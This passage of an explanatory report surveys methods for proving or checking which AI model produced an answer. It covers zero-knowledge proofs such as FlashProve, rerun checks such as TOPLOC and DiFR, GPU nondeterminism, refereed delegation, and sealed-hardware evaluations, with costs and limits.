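The prover declares how often each row occurs, and a sumcheck or similar procedure checks that the two sides match. If the trace contained the false pair (200, 180), no set of counts could make the two sides equal, except for a negligible share of the values of α and β. The same method can check that a remainder is in the right range, using a table of the integers from 0 to 999.

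The customer receives the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof. The customer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the short equations from each sumcheck, and follows the Merkle paths for the few entries that the prover opened. It accepts the answer only if every check passes.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

Early provers needed about an hour to prove inference by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to the survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), the next large step came in 2024, when zkLLM proved inference by a model with 13 billion weights in about 15 minutes.

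Later systems addressed different parts of the problem. Earlier provers either did not support the architecture of language models or ran too inefficiently, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) aimed to fix this. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token the model generates in response to a prompt. NanoZK builds a separate proof for each layer of the network. According to dcolley, checking one layer takes 24 milliseconds, and for a network 128 layers deep the proofs are about 70 times smaller than those of the older tool EZKL.

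Other teams have aimed at larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) translates a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights into a form that works with a zkSNARK. It combines proofs recursively, using one proof to verify others, so the final proof stays the same size however large the computation is.

The speeds in these results are not directly comparable, because the teams measured different things. A preprint cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one processor core, whereas zkLLM ran on a graphics processor. The time needed to check one layer is also a poor guide to how long it takes to prove a whole answer.

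The *AViD Workshop 2026* account describes proofs of inference as historically many orders of magnitude slower than inference itself. It also reports a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how several groups had narrowed the gap over the previous two years. According to the account, real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Some researchers have instead looked for evidence that takes less computation to produce. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes the cryptography that some services already use to hide the customer's question from the provider and uses it to check the answer as well. One of its protocols ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B. It resists many kinds of attack but does not give the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge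 proof.

### FlashProve

Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, and in November 2026 it released one. Its paper *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token.

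*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) give the main measurements. The prover used one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and 24 ordinary processor cores.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, 24 requests together | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | About 17 tokens a second |
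| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one; no GPU |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Customer's one-time download | About 6.5 MB |
| Overhead | About 72 times the normal GPU time, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Three design choices account for much of the speed. One takes advantage of Maverick's mixture-of-experts structure, in which many layers contain alternative blocks of weights called experts. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, explains that each of these layers has 128 experts to choose from and one that every token uses. A small part of the network, the router, picks one of the 128 for each token. FlashProve's trace includes only the experts that ran, so the work grows with the number of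 active weights, which is 17 billion. The proof also has to show that the router picked correctly, which it does without revealing which expert ran.

If the work grows in proportion to the active weights, proving an answer from a model that used all 400 billion weights for every token would take more than 20 times as long.

FlashProve also waits until the answer is complete before it starts the proof. A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. Once the whole text exists, the prover can process all the tokens together, as a model does when it reads a prompt. It can also combine requests from different customers, so that the requests share part of the work of checking the committed weights. A single proof takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds per proof. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens a second,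 but FlashProve's performance guide marks that result as unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

Maverick's compressed weights take up about 232 GB, far more than an H100 can hold, so FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's ordinary memory and passes them through the GPU in segments. A provider therefore needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory but only one GPU.

### The price of a proof

孙 quotes a reader who asked who would pay for an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The total cost depends on how many answers need a proof. At 110 tokens a second, proving a million tokens takes about 2.53 hours. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the proofs cost about $7.60 per million tokens. At $2 an hour they cost about $5, and at $4 about $10. The one-time commitment adds almost nothing to the cost per request when millions of requests share it.

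These costs are modest for a small customer. Proving a request of 1,024 tokens would cost less than one cent. If the hospital sent 200,000 such requests a year, the GPU time to prove them all would cost about $1,600. That is far below the £60,000 a year that continuous attestation would save in the earlier illustration, although the hospital's provider would also have to pay engineers to run the system.

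One H100 can prove about 9.5 million tokens a day, so a large provider that handles a trillion tokens a day would need more than 100,000 of them for proofs alone. It could realistically prove only a sample of its answers.

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts tokens in both the customer's prompt and the reply. 孙 reports that proving took no measurably longer when the team checked every reply token, but the rate for reply tokens alone was only 39.1 a second. At $3 an hour, that comes to about $21 per million reply tokens. Most AI companies charge separately for prompts and replies, so this figure is the fairer one to compare with the price of replies.

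A million proofs of 18.78 MB each take up about 18.8 terabytes. Each proof is thousands of times larger than the text of the 1,024-token request it certifies, which usually fits in a few kilobytes. Checking all of them on one thread would take 243 days. Using 24 threads on each proof in turn would still take 197 days, because the extra threads save only four seconds per proof. A customer with 24 threads would do better to check 24 proofs at once, which could take about ten days if the threads did not slow one another down.

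### Which baseline to use

The reports differ on how much FlashProve improves on earlier work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic counts only one earlier proof for Maverick, which took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve is more than 5,600 times as fast, and 杨 gives a similar figure of 5,500.

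孙 qualifies the comparison because the earlier system, VerInf, ran on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer much less powerful than a server with an H100, and because the two teams set up their proofs differently. Batching also accounts for part of the difference, since FlashProve is only about 900 times faster than VerInf when it handles one request at a time.

Proof size is better evidence of progress than proving speed, since it does not depend on how fast the machine is. VerInf's proof took up 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times as much as FlashProve's, and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. Few customers would download that much to check one answer, so the smaller size matters at least as much as the faster proving.

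Besides VerInf, the start-up Attestable may also be a rival. In August 2026 it announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. According to noze, Attestable's system handles up to 16,000 tokens, many more than FlashProve, and likewise runs on one H100. Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results.

The overhead figure also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's team compared FlashProve with vLLM, widely used software for running language models, on eight H100s. The comparison covers the prefill stage, in which the model processes its input all at once. Models generally use more GPU time per token when they generate output, so the overhead for a complete request would probably be lower than 72 times. The overhead rises to 94 times under heavy load because a busy server shares its work more efficiently among requests, so ordinary inference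 takes less compute per request while proving takes about the same amount.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work on FlashProve. 杨 writes that it contributed to the papers, code, tests and reviews. People find it hard to audit a long cryptographic design whose choices came from an AI system, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean files make up 95.2 per cent of the published repository and contain proofs that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

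The repository contains two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and a slower one in Lean. The Lean proofs establish that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. This is reassuring, but the C++ version could still accept an unusual false proof that nobody had thought to test, and an attacker would look for one. A court or regulator that needed only a few answers checked could run the Lean verifier instead.

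A person still has to confirm that the theorems express what the designers intended, because even a perfect proof would not protect the customer if it relied on a badly chosen definition. FlashProve exists as a protocol in the paper, a protocol in Lean, and a running program, and Anthropic does not promise that all three match. It provides an interactive tool to help readers review the Lean statements by hand.

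The prover has not been formally verified. This is a smaller risk for the customer than for the provider, because a sound verifier rejects false claims whatever program produced them. But a mistake in the prover could cause the verifier to reject true claims, or could leak information about the weights that the prover is supposed to hide.

Dalal, a FlashProve co-author, had tried a similar approach before. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Dalal used Claude to put the main theorems of VEIL, another cryptographic tool, into Lean. The VEIL paper contained 30 pages of new arguments. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems followed from their stated assumptions, but did not consider this a substitute for thorough review by other cryptographers. Reviewers can question whether the assumptions are the right ones, which Lean does not check.

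### Answers drawn at random

A chat service often draws each token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens a better chance, rather than always picking the one the model scores highest. FlashProve's main test covers a simpler case, in which each proof shows that a single token, the first after the prompt, was the committed model's highest-scoring choice. An honest provider that draws tokens at random could not prove this about many of its answers, because their first token would not be the highest-scoring one.

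A proof can cover a randomly drawn answer if the statement being proved includes the random number. Suppose the diagnostic model gives "benign" a probability of 60 per cent, "malignant" 30 per cent and "unclear" 10 per cent. The service draws a number *u* between 0 and 1. A value below 0.6 gives "benign", one from 0.6 to 0.9 gives "malignant", and anything higher gives "unclear". If *u* is 0.72, the answer must be "malignant", and the prover can show that the weights, the question and *u* produce that answer.

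The hospital then needs to know where *u* came from, because a provider that chose *u* after seeing the probabilities could select any of the three answers and still produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the provider can commit to a secret random number before the question arrives, and the hospital can send its own random number. Hashing the two together gives a *u* that neither side controls. The scheme must also stop the provider from discarding an unwanted answer and starting again, for example by numbering every request and using the next secret in a committed list for each one.

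A weaker statement would show only that each token had a reasonable probability. That would expose many swaps to a very different model, but a dishonest provider could still choose among the acceptable tokens. If two tokens were acceptable at each of 300 positions, someone who controlled the server could hide up to 300 bits in the answer and use this to leak secrets a little at a time. Rerunning the model to check its answer raises the same question about random numbers.

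### What stands between the prototype and a service

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt and the reply. This is enough for a short question but not for a patient's full notes, and much less than an agent reads when working through a large collection of documents. A provider can't simply split a long text into pieces, because a language model's answer may depend on all of it.

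The proofs also cover a compressed version of Maverick. The team took 4-bit weights published by a third party, each of which can take only 16 values, and converted the model to whole-number arithmetic. This is the gap Song pointed out between the model that is proved and the one actually served.

Even rare differences between the served model and its integer version add up over a long answer. If the two chose different tokens at one position in 200, and these differences occurred independently, only about 22 per cent of 300-token answers would match throughout. An honest host would then be unable to prove most of its answers in full. It could avoid this by serving the integer model directly, if that model were fast and accurate enough for its customers. Otherwise, the parties would have to agree how many mismatches to tolerate, and a dishonest host could deliberately change up to that many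 tokens.

The proof arrives after the answer, which hardly matters in a billing dispute, but a doctor may already have acted on an altered diagnosis. 孙 points out that a customer could also receive malicious text before the check exposes it, and that a later proof cannot undo a leak of information. In serious cases the hospital could hold each answer until its proof had passed. On the published figures, that would add about 75 seconds if the provider proved the request alone, or about four minutes in a batch of 24.

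Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress", and Сизов reports that no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy it. FlashProve is therefore a laboratory prototype on the readiness scale. The code is open, so outsiders can repeat the tests on Maverick, but Anthropic has not used FlashProve to prove to a customer that an answer came from Claude.

Some of the uses Anthropic proposes go beyond detecting a swapped model. For example, a software company could prove before a release that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens searching a piece of code for weaknesses and found none. At the assumed GPU price, the proofs would cost less than $10. With the present limit, though, the search would be split into nearly a thousand separate requests, each able to cover only a small part of a large program.

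Regulators could use the proofs to confirm that a provider answers the public only with approved models, if every answer must carry a proof. Anthropic also suggests using them for agreements that reserve some computers for serving customers and forbid training stronger models on those computers. A company could prove that it had done the declared inference, but it might also have been training a model, perhaps on undeclared computers. Ruling that out requires evidence about how the company used the rest of its computing power.

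## Checking an answer by running the model again

A FlashProve proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as the answer it certifies. Running the model again takes about as much GPU time as the original answer, and often less, so anyone who has the weights can check the answer with far less computation that way.

The host logs each question with any hidden instructions, the answer, and the seed (a number that fixes every random draw the software makes). The checker picks some of the logged requests, runs the same model on hardware it trusts, and compares the results. The host must commit to the log before it learns which requests the checker will pick. The hospital should also keep the answers it received. Otherwise, the host could send one answer and log another.

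Like FlashProve's prover, the checker can process all the tokens of a finished answer together and see which token the model would have chosen at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often process text three to five times faster this way than when they write it token by token. It gives a price of a few dollars per million tokens for generating text. Rerunning one in a hundred of the hospital's 200,000 yearly requests would involve about two million tokens and cost perhaps $10.

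Reruns also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from choosing the most likely token. Some customers who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Computers round floating-point numbers after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

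A GPU computes each entry of a matrix product by adding thousands of products. It splits them into groups, sums the groups in parallel and combines the subtotals. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together. Batch size changes with traffic, so the same scan could produce slightly different sums at nine in the morning and at midnight.

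These differences are tiny, but if "benign" and "malignant" have almost equal scores, a rounding error can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. Although the model always took the highest-scoring token, it produced 80 different answers. A checker that feeds in the host's answer avoids most of this divergence, because one mismatched token does not change the text that follows.

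Mixture-of-experts models add to the problem because their router also chooses by comparing scores. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that when scores are nearly tied, the router's choice can differ between runs or machines. The token then passes through different weights, which can change the result much more than the original rounding error. Karvonen and colleagues add that some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take, so other customers' questions may affect which expert handles the hospital's question.

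Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests in a batch often changed the results, but their content never did. Several mixture-of-experts models gave bit-for-bit identical results when Cankaya repeated a run under the same conditions.

### Making the arithmetic repeat exactly

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A small Qwen model run 1,000 times with these routines gave identical output each time. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5 per cent for the baseline version, while Cankaya puts it at about 20 per cent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own routines. According to *Vosti* (2026), the widely used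 serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer related modes.

A host can also limit this overhead to requests where reproducibility matters. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that writes tokens at full speed, rechecks them in a fixed order, and goes back to replace any that differ. The overhead depends mostly on how many requests need reproducible answers, so a host could turn on rechecking for diagnoses and leave it off for appointment letters.

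Fixing the order of additions for one type of chip does not guarantee the same result on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, whose matrix products matched exactly on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because adding integers in any order gives the same sum. FlashProve's proofs require an integer model, and serving one would also make reruns easier.

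Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that hosts need not change their software at all. In tests on rented Nvidia GPUs, results repeated exactly as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the weights, in the compressed form the host used
- the way the host divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the host has to log just one extra integer per step. The exceptions were a few models with integer-compressed weights, where the software added numbers in whatever order the chip's parallel threads finished.

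The checker does not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In a test on one attention block of a small Qwen model, none of 71 million intermediate values differed from the GPU's. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical requests a day from a model with 100 billion active weights would take roughly 30 server processors or more, because imitating a GPU multiplies the base requirement of about three by at least ten. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, although Cankaya found that their routers use no new kinds of arithmetic.

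Exact matching leaves the host no excuse for a discrepancy. It can also expose unreported work, because secretly adding requests to a batch would often change the rounding of the others. Routines whose results don't depend on batch size remove this clue, so an inspector looking for hidden work might not want the host to use them.

### Accepting small differences

Where hosts use many kinds of chip and software, a checker can instead test whether its result differs from the host's by more than rounding could explain. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Rounding disturbs large activations less than small ones, so every 32 tokens the host records the 128 largest values in the last layer and their positions. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes. TOPLOC instead stores the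 coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which reduces the record to 258 bytes.

The checker recomputes the activations and compares their sizes and digits with the originals. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its scale, or if the digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches. When the team secretly told the model to praise tacos, there were at least 67. TOPLOC added 0.26 milliseconds per token. It made no errors in these tests, but the team had set its limits after studying the honest results, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence.

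TOPLOC cannot detect which model wrote the text. A dishonest host could write the answer with a small model, then run the large model over it once and record genuine activations. This would save the host money, because running the large model over a finished text is cheaper than generating the text with it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that small changes to the prompt or the weights are also hard to detect.

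Karvonen and colleagues solve this problem by checking the random draws. Most serving software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "benign" scores 2.0 and "malignant" 1.6, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the model should answer "malignant". If the host returned "benign", the gap between the two totals is 0.2. Their test, Token-DiFR, averages these gaps over many tokens and flags the host if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

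With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The team scored how well the test separated honest hosts from dishonest ones at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens against a copy of the model with 4-bit weights. Subtler changes, such as coarser rounding of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

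Token-DiFR was weaker when the host and checker used different hardware. For a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, honest runs on different GPUs varied so much that the test could not reliably detect a host that had made the model's choices slightly more random, though it could when the host and checker used the same equipment.

A second test, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens but has the same blind spot as TOPLOC, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it alongside the seed test in critical applications.

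Customers of open-weight models can use Token-DiFR today, without the host's help, by requesting answers generated without random sampling. However, a dishonest host could recognise such requests and use the genuine model only for them. Customers can check ordinary traffic only if the host lets them set the seed and discloses how it samples tokens.

Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. If six positions in an answer allowed a choice between two tokens, someone who controlled the server could still leak six bits. Cankaya objects that statistical tests limit such leaks without stopping them. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard, a co-author of *DiFR*, presented a recomputation prototype designed to overcome non-determinism. *AViD Workshop 2026* does not report its error rates or overhead.

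In 2025, Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, which it had developed, to check text generated on computers it did not control. It used the text to train a model called INTELLECT-2. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking a batch of text could be up to 100 times faster than generating it. Prime Intellect rewarded contributors for valid batches and penalized them for invalid ones, and contributors could not tell in advance which batches it would check. This counts as a pilot on the readiness scale, although TOPLOC's developer ran the checks.

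### Settling a dispute between two hosts

A customer that cannot run a large model can pay two hosts to answer the same question. If the answers agree, the customer accepts them. If they differ, a referee works out which host is wrong without repeating the whole computation. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation.

Each host uses a Merkle tree to commit to the state of its computation after every step. Suppose there are eight steps, and the hosts agree at the start and disagree at the end. The referee compares their states after step four and finds that they match. The states differ after step six but match after step five, so the dispute is about step six. The referee recomputes that step from the inputs both hosts accept to find out which host made the error. Each comparison halves the range, so a million steps need about 20 comparisons. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic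 Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of this kind for language models and other neural networks.

Refereed delegation works only if at least one host is honest, because if both hosts return the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle. The hospital would need hosts with different owners, and preferably different cloud suppliers, since one corrupt supplier could alter the model on both hosts. It would also pay for every answer twice, though this is still far cheaper than a proof.

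Decentralised networks, in which strangers earn money by lending their computers, particularly need a way to check answers. Blockchains normally have every participant repeat every computation. *AZR* (2026) notes that running even a modest language model would exceed Ethereum's limit on computation per block by many orders of magnitude. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a network that reruns the model when someone disputes an answer and checks whether the outputs are identical.

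Work on these networks has mainly shown how much depends on exact arithmetic. *EigenAI* warns that a single-bit difference would make it impossible to tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one. In May 2026, researchers from New York University and the network company Gensyn won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Best Poster Award* (2026) for a method of checking machine-learning programs that uses exactly reproducible operations. This work advances the engineering, but it does not show how often two paid strangers would collude if a false answer were worth a lot of money.

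### Cheaper evidence with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a compromise between a proof and a rerun. The host commits to all its intermediate values, as it would for a full proof, but reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the answer back to the question. This cuts the time to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds.

Checking only a sample of steps takes less computation but weakens soundness. Even a small sample should expose a host that swaps in a different model, because the values would differ throughout the computation. A single false step is easier to hide, since a check of ten random steps out of a thousand would miss it 99 per cent of the time. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of faking the intermediate values of an image classifier and of Llama-2-7B. All of them failed, but a cleverer attack might succeed. They recommend the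 method for hosts that answer many questions and would face a penalty if caught cheating.

The checks derived from privacy methods rely on hiding the test from the host. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, the customer encrypts the question so the host can compute on it without reading it. The customer also inserts, at random places, three extra tokens whose scores under the genuine model are already known. The host cannot tell these tokens from the rest, so it cannot run the genuine model only on them.

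The scores separate models very well. On the paper's measure of distance, honest runs differed by at most 11, while a model given one extra training step differed by at least 471. But a host could leave out one token of the question and process the others correctly. In a 128-token question, the omitted token would not be among the three test tokens about 98 per cent of the time, and the host would then pass.

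A second version of the protocol prevents this by adding one of 100 secret noise patterns to the question and checking that the output reflects the same pattern. A cheating host has at most a 1 per cent chance of guessing the pattern. The check recognises the right pattern about 99 per cent of the time, so if the errors were independent, a customer who required a match at all 128 positions would reject about 72 per cent of honest answers. Allowing some mismatches would fix this but make cheating easier.

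This version was much faster than zkLLM but still took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B. FlashProve has since proved about 39 reply tokens a second for a far larger model. The remaining advantage of this version is privacy, since it hides the hospital's question from the host and FlashProve does not.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that provides both privacy and verification. It splits the work between two servers and runs 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the privacy system behind the 22-second figure. A customer needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB to run it locally. The protocol works even if both servers are dishonest, as long as they don't work together, but it requires the model's weights to be public.

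### Who can be allowed to hold the weights

The main objection to recomputation is that the checker needs the weights, so a hospital that uses a closed model cannot rerun it. If the developer gave the weights to an auditor, the hospital would have to trust the auditor's reruns, and thieves would have another place to steal the weights from. The auditor would also see the patients' notes.

One reply is to rerun the model inside sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer would send encrypted weights to a TEE running a comparison program that both sides had inspected, and the TEE would release only the result of the comparison. Rerunning a small sample takes far fewer of these machines than serving every customer from them. The parties could keep the machines in a guarded room, which would help against the physical attacks that TEEs resist poorly.

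Model size is a harder problem. According to the AViD account, current sealed hardware is generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale because their weights fill several terabytes of memory. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) reduces the TEE's load by having an ordinary GPU do the attention calculations, which relate each token to the others, while the TEE only checks them. Checking was 11 to 19 times faster than repeating the work inside the TEE. It caught every error the team introduced and rejected no honest result. Its tolerance was twice the largest difference seen in honest runs, so a small enough change could still go undetected.

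Rival companies or governments might not trust the same chip maker, so *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers it trusts. Devices on the network would record the data entering and leaving the data centre, both sets of computers would rerun the declared work, and the two sides would compare the results confidentially. Because the developer's weights would pass through machines supplied by its rival, the system would also have to control everything that left those machines.

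## Proving a test result while model and test stay secret

A rerun can show that a host used the committed model, but a buyer also wants to know how well that model performs. Testing it is difficult because the developer will not share the weights and the evaluator will not share the test questions. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and there are growing calls to protect their weights for national security reasons. The evaluator keeps the questions secret because the developer might train on them, even by accident.

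Such leaks appear to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. When evaluators send questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives them in plain text. Only contracts and promises not to keep logs protect the questions.

The hospital has a third concern, which is whether the score belongs to the model answering its own questions.

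### Running the test inside a sealed machine

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers all three concerns. The developer and the auditor each send their secrets, encrypted, to a TEE, which runs the test and releases only the score. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand. The protocol then has four steps:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer first makes a smaller copy. A TEE starts from a published software image, creates a public and a private key, and issues an attestation that covers the image and the public key. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE then compresses the model *M* into *M*′, hashes both, and signs a statement that *M*′ came from *M*.
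2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE starts in the same way. The developer uploads *M*′ and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, all encrypted. The test runs in a sandbox, which keeps the uploaded code away from the software that does the measuring and signing. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to one overall result *R*, and shuts down.
3. **Publish.** The signed statements go into a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but cannot quietly rewrite. Anyone can look up which model got which score on which test without seeing the model or the test.
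4. **Serve.** Another TEE downloads the statements, loads the model and checks its hash against the log. If they differ, it shuts down. Otherwise the customer sends an encrypted question and gets back the answer with a signature over the model's hash, the question, the answer and *R*.

If the diagnostic model later gave a dangerous answer, the hospital could show the regulator the signed record as evidence that the audit had missed something.

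The signature in the second step must cover the score. The paper's description includes the score, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test, so a programmer who copied it literally would let someone publish a false score with a genuine signature. The first step shows that the compressed model *M*′ came from the full model *M*, but not that the two perform equally well. A hospital using *M* would still have to accept a score measured on *M*′.

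### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the sealed environments that Amazon offers on its cloud servers. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the team ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on four CPU cores. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke harmful replies).

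| Measure | Sealed, 4-bit, four cores | Unsealed, 4-bit, four cores | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Sealing the machine made little difference to the scores. With 500 questions, an MMLU score has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, far more than the gap between the two 4-bit runs. The GPU run scored higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its greater precision and a different limit on the length of its input. The sealed model also lost points because it often replied in a form the scoring program could not read. Excluding those replies raises its score to 57.4 per cent.

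The sealed run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an *unsealed* processor. Sealing multiplied the cost by another 2.2, mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine to get four cores for the enclave.

For a one-off test, the price hardly matters. A million tokens would cost $58, although one machine would need more than six days to process them. One machine would be too slow to serve customers. If the hospital sent 200,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a year, the machine would take about three and a half years to answer a year's requests. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on sealed GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

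### Sealed GPUs

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's name for computing inside TEEs. It works with a sealed virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) on a main processor that uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. Each chip supplies its own attestation, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them.

Reports on evaluations with these GPUs usually cite Nvidia's figure of a slowdown of less than 5 per cent. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) found a much larger slowdown when they ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, the H100's successor. The throughput overhead was about 63 per cent at worst and fell to 35 per cent as the GPU handled more requests at once. The delay before the first token rose by 11 to 38 per cent, and it rose least for the longest prompts.

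The overhead comes from data moving between the two chips. Each transfer must be encrypted and copied through memory outside the sealed area, which takes a smaller share of the time when the GPU has more calculation to do. An evaluator can send test questions in large batches, so the lower figures are the better guide for audits. Even the highest figure is much smaller than the overhead of a FlashProve proof.

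Intel and AMD have designed trusted I/O, which would let a sealed processor and a GPU exchange data without the extra copying. Nvidia's confidential GPUs did not yet support it when Schambach and colleagues ran their tests. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will replace SGX, its older TEE technology, with TDX and add trusted I/O.

Many companies manage their servers with a program called Kubernetes, whose administrators can normally enter even a sealed virtual machine and read the data there. EnclaveX releases the decryption keys only to a program that has passed its own attestation. This adds about 0.015 seconds to a check that takes 1.16 seconds. The team had to skip part of that check because the Intel system was a pre-production model and the checking software did not recognise every measurement the H200 reported.

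### Pilots with outside evaluators

The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) used stand-ins for the secret model and test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows from a set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

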